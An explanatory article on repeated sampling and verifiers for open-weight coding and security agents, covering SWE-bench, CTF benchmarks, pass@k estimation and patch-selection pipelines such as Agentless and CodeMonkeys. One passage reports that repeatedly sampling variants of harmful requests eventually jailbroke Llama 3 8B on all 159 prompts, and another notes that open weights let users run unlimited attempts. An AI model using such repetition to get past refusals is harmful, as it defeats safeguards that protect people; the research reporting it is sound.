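# Repeated sampling, verifiers and local inference in open-weight coding and security agents

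## Open-weight agents, repeated attempts and verifiers

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same task many times, with some randomness in its output, and keeping one of the results. A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally, so more attempts raise the chance of getting at least one correct result. Researchers first studied the method on short programs and school mathematics. They now also apply it to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Some of these agents repair faulty software and others exploit it. In both cases, the benefit of extra attempts depends on whether a person or a program can identify the successful ones.

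Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several DeepSeek models are open-weight, unlike GPT-4 and Claude, which users access through a paid service. Local inference means running a model on hardware the user owns or rents rather than through the developer's service.

### Scaffolds and attempts

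A language model by itself only produces text. The agent scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, prompts and a loop of actions and observations. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a typical loop. The model reads its memory of the task so far and writes a response that contains an action, usually a shell command. The framework runs the command, adds the output to the memory and starts the loop again. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a step limit. The Cybench agent's memory holds only the initial prompt and the last three exchanges, but other scaffolds manage memory differently.

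The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model, so a success rate applies to a model in a particular scaffold. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the open-weight, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder in two scaffolds on the same 300 software repairs. It solved 3.0% with OpenHands, which provides a terminal and a file editor and leaves the planning to the model. It solved 19.0% with Moatless Tools, which confines the model to a predefined workflow. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of those 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

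An attempt is one complete run of an agent at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer. Researchers also call it a sample, a rollout or a trajectory. "Sample" can mislead because in older work it meant a single block of generated text. For agents, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts the entire multi-turn exchange between model and scaffold as one attempt. Pan and colleagues collected successful attempts as training data, and these averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task, limits how long an attempt can run.

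In the simplest form of repeated sampling, every attempt starts from the same prompt and has no access to the others. Attempts then differ because of the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token. The best temperature depends on how many attempts the user plans to make. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that, for one of the smaller models it tested, 0.2 worked best with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Attempts vary more at the higher temperature, which helps when only one of them has to be right.

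### Repairing software: SWE-bench

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. The agent receives the text of one such issue and a copy of the repository, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The task is large compared with writing a single function. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the developers' own fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files.

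Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after the developers' fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The tests that change from failing to passing are the main check on an agent's patch. A second group, which passes both before and after the developers' fix, shows whether the patch has broken something else. A patch resolves the issue only if both groups pass, and OpenAI notes that the agent never sees these tests. An agent can still run the repository's existing tests or write its own, but these do not determine the result.

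Two subsets recur in the literature:

- **SWE-bench Lite** has 300 tasks, which Jimenez and colleagues chose to be more self-contained and cheaper to run.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the originals for vague issue descriptions and for tests that reject valid patches, and drew the subset from those that survived.

When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set, and scores have since risen greatly. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successor benchmarks that cover other languages, images and longer tasks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which presents an open-weight repair agent, still reports its Python results on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench's public leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so some headline figures already include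 repeated sampling.

### Exploiting software: capture the flag

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge contains a deliberately vulnerable program or weak cryptography. The player must find and exploit the weakness to obtain a secret string, the flag. Security teams have long used these challenges for teaching and competition, and researchers also use them to measure what agents can do.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the target is a web login that requires a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code and the address of a running server. One source file reveals the username and password. Another has a flaw in how it compares the one-time codes, so it accepts an input of the wrong data type. An agent that notices both can log in and read the flag. The local copy contains only a dummy flag, and the real one is on the server, so the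 agent needs a working exploit to get it.

Their benchmark has 40 tasks from four competitions. They measure difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. InterCode-CTF is an easier set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten InterCode-CTF tasks that it reports as faulty.

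An agent making repeated attempts at a CTF task often has a signal of success that a coding agent on SWE-bench lacks, since a wrong patch can look just like a right one. A flag usually has a recognisable form, and the prompt in *InterCode* (2023) describes it to the agent. An agent that prints a matching string therefore has strong evidence of success before grading. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), the agent also learns whether a submitted flag is correct and can continue if it is wrong.

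Both kinds of task normally run in a resettable environment, which the user can restore to its starting state after a failed attempt. A fresh copy of a repository or a restarted container is enough. Repeated sampling relies on this to give every attempt the same task.

### Coverage, best@k and the verifier

Coverage, which many papers write as pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Best@k is the share of tasks solved when a verifier chooses which one of the *k* attempts to submit. A verifier judges an attempt without using the reference answer. It can be a test suite, a trained model or a captured flag. An oracle verifier is never wrong. In practice it is usually the benchmark's own hidden tests, which a real user does not have.

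Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one repair, and two of the ten patches are correct. Coverage counts the task as solved. What the user gets depends on the choice:

| How the user chooses one of the ten patches | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| At random among those that pass the user's own tests, which accept both correct patches and two of the eight wrong ones | 50% |
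| With a trained model that gives its highest score to a wrong patch | 0% |
| With an oracle verifier | 100% |

The tests in the second row accept two of the eight wrong attempts, which gives this verifier a false acceptance rate of 25%.

The same ten attempts also yield an estimate of coverage for smaller numbers. If *n* attempts contain *c* correct ones, Chen and colleagues estimate the chance that *k* attempts include a success as

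pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* attempts come from the failures. With ten attempts and two successes this gives 20% for one attempt, 78% for five and 100% for ten. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark's coverage. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take the observed success rate of 20% and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, but this gives 67% for five attempts. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and they generate 200 attempts per task so that the estimate is also reasonably stable.

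Success with repeated attempts is thus the product of two factors:

success = (chance that a correct attempt exists) × (chance that it is selected, given that it exists).

Brown and colleagues call the two factors coverage and precision. Across a benchmark, coverage is pass@k, precision is the share of covered tasks on which the verifier picks a correct attempt, and their product is best@k. In an early result from Chen and colleagues, their best model produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems. When they submitted only the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of problems. The precision of this selection method was therefore about 57%.

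Coverage and the chance of correct selection are related. Tasks that an agent solves only after hundreds of attempts have few correct attempts among many wrong ones, which makes them the hardest cases for a verifier. Higher coverage can therefore come with a lower chance of correct selection, and pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate of a user without the hidden tests.

### What open weights change

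Repeated sampling also works with hosted models, but the customer pays for every call, and the developer can cap the volume or refuse the request. At the 2024 prices in Brown and colleagues' comparison, one attempt at a SWE-bench issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.17, so 250 attempts would have cost about $42 per issue. Someone who runs a model locally pays for hardware and electricity but no fee per call, and the developer cannot limit the number of attempts after publishing the weights.

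Open weights also make it easier to improve the selection step. A trained verifier needs examples of right and wrong attempts, preferably from the model whose attempts it will score. The standard method, described in *V-STaR* (2024), is to sample many solutions from the generating model, label each as correct or incorrect, and train a second model on the labelled solutions. Pan and colleagues did this for coding agents, using attempts from both their own open-weight agent and proprietary models, which worked better than using either source alone. The owner of a local model can produce as much of this data as they need, provided there are training tasks with reliable tests.

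### Origins

The pass@k measure predates large language models for code. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into programs and searched among alternative translations of each line. With a budget of 100 compilations per program, this search raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made pass@k standard in 2021 with Codex, a model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They pointed out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best attempt, and that a programmer using autocomplete has no oracle.

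The same difficulty was greater for math word problems, which have no test suite. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a written solution is correct. For each problem they generated 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

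DeepMind's AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), generated up to a million programs for each competitive programming problem but submitted at most ten. It first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% but could still leave thousands. It then ran the remaining programs on newly generated inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. With a million programs per problem, it solved 34.2% of the validation problems.

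These systems generated a program or a solution in one pass. In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended repeated sampling to full agent runs. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, with the hidden tests as the verifier.

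## How the share of solved tasks grows with the number of attempts

The founding result on repeated sampling with coding agents comes from Brown and colleagues, who ran an unmodified DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in the Moatless Tools scaffold 250 times on each SWE-bench Lite issue, for a total of 75,000 runs. The share of issues solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%, from CodeStory Aide, a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

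The 56% is coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. CodeStory Aide reached 43% without using those tests to select a correct attempt, so the comparison favours the open-weight model.

A second comparison uses the same scaffold, Moatless Tools, for all three models. In one attempt, GPT-4o solved 24.0% of the issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model covered 29.6%, at a lower total price. The DeepSeek model's coverage rose by 14 percentage points between one attempt and five, and by another 26 between five and 250. Growth therefore slowed from about 20 points per tenfold increase in attempts to about 16.

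On tasks that need only a single block of text, Brown and colleagues went up to 10,000 attempts. The share of problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, the share rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Some of the gain on MATH may be luck, because the grader checks only the final answer, and a short number is easier to get right by chance than a working program.

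On CodeContests, all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts implies, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success on a given problem is below about 0.03% per attempt, though it may not be exactly zero.

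### Estimating the curve from one batch of attempts

The same 75,000 runs yield the whole curve between one and 250 attempts. Brown and colleagues used the estimator from Chen and colleagues, averaged over tasks:

pass@k = (1/T) · Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

T is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the number of correct attempts among the n at task i, k is the attempt budget being evaluated, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

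Because each set of k attempts is a fair sample of what k attempts would achieve, the bracket equals, on average, the true value 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the task's real chance of success per attempt. Substituting the observed rate cᵢ/n for p gives a result that is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so overestimating p by some amount raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

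At k = 1 the bracket reduces to cᵢ/n, so the 15.9% is an average over all 75,000 runs. At k = 250 each issue has only one possible set of runs, so the 56% is simply 168 issues out of 300. A coverage curve is therefore least stable at its right-hand end. The estimator does not apply beyond k = n, so any figure there is an extrapolation.

### The fitted curve and its exceptions

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their curves:

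log c ≈ a·k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and benchmark. Both are negative. Coverage is below 1, so its logarithm is negative, and a is the value of that logarithm at one attempt. Because b is negative, k^b shrinks as k grows, and coverage climbs towards 100%.

A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, a little below the measured 29.6%. It reaches 75% only at about 7,000 attempts, but the experiment stopped at 250, so this is only a rough indication of how many attempts further gains might take.

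Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is less exact than the laws relating a model's training compute to its error. It fits badly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems graded automatically by a proof checker. When b is negative, the formula's coverage approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it cannot describe a model that has no chance of solving some of the tasks. It also cannot fit Pythia's results on CodeContests, where coverage is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

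Models from one family have curves with about the same slope but different starting points when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic axis. If a small model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40%, larger models in the family also need about ten times as many, but they reach 20% in fewer attempts.

### Why growth is slow

The share of solved tasks grows slowly even though repeated attempts work quickly on any single task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall on each of 128 MATH problems with Pythia models, and on each prompt in repeated jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many variants of a harmful request until a model complies. The average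 over all problems or prompts, however, usually followed the much slower power law.

One proposed explanation for how coverage, the share of tasks solved, grows with the number of attempts is that tasks differ in their chance of success per attempt. A task with chance p typically needs about 1/p attempts. After k attempts at each task, an agent has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. Going from k to 10k attempts mainly adds tasks with p between 1/(10k) and 1/k. If a benchmark has equally many tasks in each tenfold range of p, such as 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved tasks, and coverage grows with the logarithm of k.

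The power law follows from a more specific assumption about the hardest tasks. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at success chance p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that density. If f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) close to zero, with C and b positive, the share of tasks with p below 1/k is about (C/b)·k^(−b). Most of the unsolved tasks are in this group. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the precise version, which for large k is

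−log(coverage) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number once b is known. This is Brown and colleagues' formula with the signs moved, since Schaeffer and colleagues write both constants as positive. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, namely that a power law in the average requires this pattern of success chances near zero. A small b means that many tasks have chances close to zero, and growth is slower.

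Attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct are an exception that supports the explanation, because they succeeded faster than any power law would allow. All 159 harmful prompts worked within the permitted number of attempts, so that model had no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average down. Neither dataset involves coding agents, but the mathematics requires only independent attempts and a spread of success chances.

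The curve therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty and partly because researchers prefer to report regular patterns. A company's backlog of bugs could have a different spread of difficulty and a different curve.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 20 tasks, a 5% chance on another 30, and a 0.1% chance on the remaining 50. The average chance is 11.55%. The table gives the expected number of solved tasks in each group, and its last column gives the expected number if every task had the average chance.

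| Attempts | 20 tasks at 0.5 | 30 tasks at 0.05 | 50 tasks at 0.001 | Coverage | Coverage if all tasks had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 33% | 71% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 4.8 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 11.1 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The two columns on the right start from the same single-attempt score. Ten attempts would solve 71% of the benchmark if all tasks were equally hard, but they solve only 33% of the uneven mix. By then the easy tasks are nearly all solved, so almost all further gains come from harder ones. Coverage rises by 21 points from one to ten attempts and by 22 from ten to a hundred, so the curve looks logarithmic over this range even though each group follows an exponential.

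Suppose instead that the 50 hard tasks are impossible for the agent. Coverage at ten attempts would be 32%, almost the same as before. At 250 attempts it would be 50% rather than 61%, and more attempts would not raise it. Ten attempts per task are therefore too few to distinguish between these two agents.

To forecast coverage at larger k, Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the per-task success rates and computing coverage from it, instead of extending the average curve. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from a direct fit. The method still has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution where the attempts provide little data.

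### Variety among attempts

The calculation treats each p as given, but p depends on how the model samples and on its training. An agent that makes the same wrong fix nearly every time has a p close to zero on that task, and extra attempts mostly produce the same patch.

Raising the temperature is the usual way to add variety among attempts. For SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues tried 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 on 50 of the issues and chose 1.6, much higher than the 0.6 they used for mathematics and competitive programming. The best setting also depends on the model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an untuned Qwen2.5 model did worse above 1.0 because its text became incoherent, while a version tuned with reinforcement learning was largely unaffected.

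Repeated attempts by a repair agent can produce differently worded patches that make similar repairs. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined sets of eight attempts by the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B. On average, the eight attempts contained 5.8 distinct patches but edited only 1.4 distinct locations in the code. If the location is wrong, most of those patches fail.

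Varying the instructions can help more than repeated sampling with the same ones. When Mohsin and colleagues gave the agent eight different descriptions of how to approach a repair, at least one of the resulting runs solved 305 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, or 61%. Eight attempts with ordinary sampling covered just under half, but the budgets differed, so the comparison is only approximate. Forcing variety can also lower the success rate. A procedure that made the agent spread its edits over different locations in advance resolved 42.0% of issues, compared with 44.2% for simple independent retries. Both figures count the patch that the procedure submitted, so they depend on selection as well as coverage.

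Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower kind of task, can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which an automatic check marks each of the model's answers right or wrong and training makes the right ones more likely. They measured a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at several stages of this training, on mathematics problems outside its training set:

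| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model succeed much more often on problems it could already solve occasionally, but the model stopped solving some problems it had solved only rarely. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. In one range of problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. They then raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's, but this narrowed the gap only slightly.

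The loss is small next to the gain in pass@1, and the trained model is the better choice for a user limited to ten attempts. The loss also varies with the training method. After shorter training with six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the same problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some of the algorithms caused no loss. Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested.

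Other researchers disagree about how general the loss is. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-2B and found that longer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, concentrated the model's output on a single line of reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several reinforcement-trained models with their starting points and found no consistent fall in pass@k. That comparison stopped at ten attempts, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' data, in which the untuned models overtake the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

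Work from 2026 suggests that the loss of output diversity comes from the details of training rather than from fine-tuning in general. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one supervised stage left only 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model kept at least 71% on every task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can correct models that are too uniform or too varied.

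Training can also target coverage directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then adds a teacher's guidance until some attempts succeed. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) found a similar benefit for repair agents. A Qwen2.5 model trained with guidance beat one trained without it, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts.

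### Newer coding agents

Open-weight coding agents now solve far more issues on the first attempt than the DeepSeek model did in 2024, so extra attempts may now add less. Mohsin and colleagues measured the coverage of Qwen3-Coder-30B at one and eight attempts as released, after supervised fine-tuning on repair attempts, and after further reinforcement learning. They tested it on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified that were not used in either training stage.

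| Benchmark | State of the model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (270 issues) | As released | 31.9% | 46.7% | 14.8 |
| | Supervised | 35.2% | 51.1% | 15.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% | 17.7 |
| SWE-PolyBench | As released | 20.4% | 24.6% | 4.2 |
| | Supervised | 24.2% | 30.2% | 6.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 31.8% | 41.6% | 9.8 |
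| SWE-bench Pro | As released | 2.3% | 7.4% | 5.1 |
| | Supervised | 15.7% | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 22.8% | 2.6 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the gain from extra attempts shrinks as pass@1 rises, but on the other two benchmarks it grows. On a fourth set of 113 tasks, the model solved none in any state, even with eight attempts.

The first of the eight attempts always used the model's most probable tokens and the other seven used a temperature of 0.7, so pass@1 is not the average success rate of the eight. On the Verified issues, that average was 26.0%, 30.2% and 36.0% in the three states. Measured from the average instead of pass@1, the gains are 20.7, 20.9 and 24.7 points, and they still increase with training.

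Both patterns are possible because the gain from extra attempts depends on p, the chance that a single attempt solves the task. Going from one attempt to eight raises the chance of success by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This gain peaks at 65 percentage points when p is about 0.26 and disappears when p is 0 or 1. Training therefore increases the gain when it lifts tasks from near zero into the middle range, and reduces it when it lifts them from the middle range to near certainty. The small gain on SWE-bench Pro after reinforcement learning suggests that the model either solves an issue on the first attempt or almost never does, while many issues on Verified evidently remain in between.

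Mohsin and colleagues stopped at eight attempts, so their data cannot show whether the trained models would fall behind at hundreds of attempts, as trained models did in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

Other recent results for open-weight agents give best@k rather than coverage. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists several such scores on SWE-bench Verified, and *SWE-World* (2026) adds one for its agent SWT-32B:

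| Agent | One attempt | Best@k | k | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-32B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 16 | 16.8 |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6% | 58.8% | 16 | 6.2 |
| SWT-32B | 55.0% | 68.2% | 8 | 13.2 |
| SWE-Master-32B | 61.4% | 70.8% | 8 | 9.4 |

The weakest agent gains the most, but the gains of the others don't consistently follow their strength, and each team selected among attempts differently. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, ranks attempts by simulating their test results. The choice of verifier alone can account for differences of this size. With the same eight attempts per issue from SWT-32B, SWE-World's own verifier reached 68.2%, while two earlier ones reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

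## Choosing among attempts by running tests

When someone first reports a bug, the repository usually has no test that triggers it. A user who runs an agent 40 times on that bug may get 40 different patches and have no hidden tests to check them against.

The user can still run the repository's existing tests, ask the model to write new ones, or take a vote among the patches. *Agentless* (2024) describes a repair system that does all three. Agentless is a pipeline, which means that the software fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills them in. For each issue, GPT-4o proposes four sets of code locations to edit and writes ten patches for each set. The pipeline then reduces these 40 patches to one:

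1. It runs the repository's existing tests on the original code and keeps those that pass. The model removes any test that a correct fix might legitimately break. The pipeline runs the rest, the regression tests, on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
2. The model writes 40 candidate tests from the issue description. Each should print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. The pipeline discards tests that do not print the first message on the original code, and picks the most common of the rest as its reproduction test. It then keeps only the patches that make this test print "Issue resolved". If no patch does, it ignores the test.
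3. It strips comments and formatting from the remaining patches and submits the one that occurs most often.

The reproduction test substitutes for SWE-bench's hidden tests of the reported bug, and the regression tests substitute for the hidden tests that check whether a patch breaks anything else. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a newer scaffold that still runs both kinds of substitute test.

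The table shows what each step added on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. For 126 of them, at least one of the 40 patches was correct. The last column gives the share of those 126 issues for which the pipeline submitted a correct patch.

| Selection rule | Issues solved | Share of all issues | Share of covered issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 | 25.7% | 61% |
| Regression tests, then vote | 81 | 27.0% | 64% |
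| Regression tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 | 32.0% | 76% |
| Oracle verifier | 126 | 42.0% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from the reproduction test, which also took $0.25 of the $0.70 that the pipeline spent per issue.

The reproduction test helped even though it was often wrong. The pipeline found a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests printed "Issue resolved" when run on the real fix. *Agentless* attributes some of these failures to issue descriptions that leave out necessary details, such as the exact wording of an error message. Because of the fallback in step 2, a test that rejects every patch has no effect on the choice, so a bad test does harm only when it accepts some wrong patches and rejects the correct ones.

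A model chooses the regression tests by judgment, so it can also choose the wrong ones. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the model may keep an irrelevant test that a correct patch fails, or drop a test that would have caught a regression. The effect was small on SWE-bench Lite, where Agentless solved 96 issues and would have solved 98 with the benchmark's own list of regression tests.

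Agentless solved 80 issues with four patches per issue and 96 with 40, but more than 40 brought no further improvement. Once one patch has a clear lead in the vote, later patches rarely overtake it, so voting helps least on issues where correct patches are rare.

### SWE-RL: 500 patches from an open model

The same approach works with open-weight models. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Agentless resolved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues with GPT-4o, 42.0% with DeepSeek-V3 and 49.2% with DeepSeek-R1. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted similar results from a model about a tenth that size.

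Llama3-SWE-RL-70B is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained further with reinforcement learning on public pull requests. The reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the patch the developers merged. The training covered only repair, but the model could also write the tests that the pipeline needed.

Their pipeline, Agentless Mini, generates 500 patches per issue at a temperature of 1.0 and uses up to 30 reproduction tests instead of one. It first keeps the patches with the fewest regression failures. It then groups patches that pass exactly the same reproduction tests and scores each group:

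score = (number of patches in the group) × (number of tests they pass)²

Squaring the number of tests passed gives it more weight than the number of patches in a group. A group of 200 patches that pass 4 tests scores 3,200, while a group of 50 patches that pass 10 tests scores 5,000 and wins. A vote within the winning group decides which patch to submit.

With this rule and 500 patches per issue, the model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 33.6% with 20 patches and 40.0% with 160, so the last 340 added only one percentage point. Raising the number of reproduction tests to 20 lifted the score from 38.8% to 41.0%, and ten more made no difference.

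Wei and colleagues do not report a score for the same pipeline without selection. The closest comparison is the model's 34.8% with a single patch when told which files to edit. Agentless Mini has to find those files itself, so the gain over a single attempt is probably larger than the six-point difference between the two scores. The paper also doesn't report coverage, so it is unclear whether the score levelled off because further samples added no new correct patches or because the tests failed to identify them.

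The procedure also needs a lot of computation beyond running the model. With 500 patches and 30 reproduction tests, one issue can require 15,000 test runs, plus the regression tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical for projects whose code is computationally demanding.

### CodeMonkeys: writing each patch with its own test

Agentless writes its patches without running them and tests them only afterwards. In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the model develops each patch together with a test and revises both. CodeMonkeys resolved 57.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. That result reflects the abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, which wrote the patches and tests and chose the final patch. The open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only scanned the codebase for relevant files.

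For each patch, the model first writes a script that should report whether the bug is present. It runs the script on the original code and revises it until it judges the script correct. It then writes a patch, runs the script on the code with and without the patch, and decides whether to change the patch, change the script or stop. The script may still need changes because one that always reports a bug looks correct until the model runs it on repaired code. Each of the two stages can take up to eight rounds.

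CodeMonkeys repeats this process ten times per issue, which produces ten patches and ten scripts. It runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts. Claude then writes a new test to distinguish these three and receives the results for each patch and for the original code. It can write more tests before choosing one of the patches.

| Choice among the ten patches | Share of SWE-bench Verified resolved |
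|---|---|
| Random | 45.8% |
| CodeMonkeys' selection | 57.4% |
| Oracle verifier (coverage) | 69.8% |

The selection method therefore recovers about half the difference between a random choice and a perfect one. It submits a correct patch for 82% of the issues that have one.

Running code was important to this result. When Claude read all ten patches and chose one without running anything, it did worse than simply picking the patch that passed the most test scripts. It did better than that method when it chose among only the top three patches, and better still when it could also write new tests. Ehrlich and colleagues note that CodeMonkeys does not use the repository's existing tests, so it has no direct protection against patches that break other features.

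The full run over 500 issues cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per issue. Writing the patches accounted for 60% of this, writing the scripts 19%, scanning the codebase 15% and the final selection 6%. Once there were a few patches and a few rounds for each, spending the same amount on more of either gave similar coverage, but each additional patch makes the choice harder for the user. An attempt ends when the model approves a patch, so more rounds cannot correct a wrong patch that it has already approved.

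The selection stage can also choose among patches from different agents. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled CodeMonkeys' submissions with those of the four leading systems of January 2025. At least one of the five patches was correct for 80.8% of issues. CodeMonkeys' selection solved 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best single system and 60.9% expected from random choice. It closed only about a quarter of the gap between random choice and perfect selection, compared with half when choosing among CodeMonkeys' own patches. *TestGRAD* (2026) applies test-based selection to a stronger pool of up to six agents, the best of which resolves 79.2% of issues alone.

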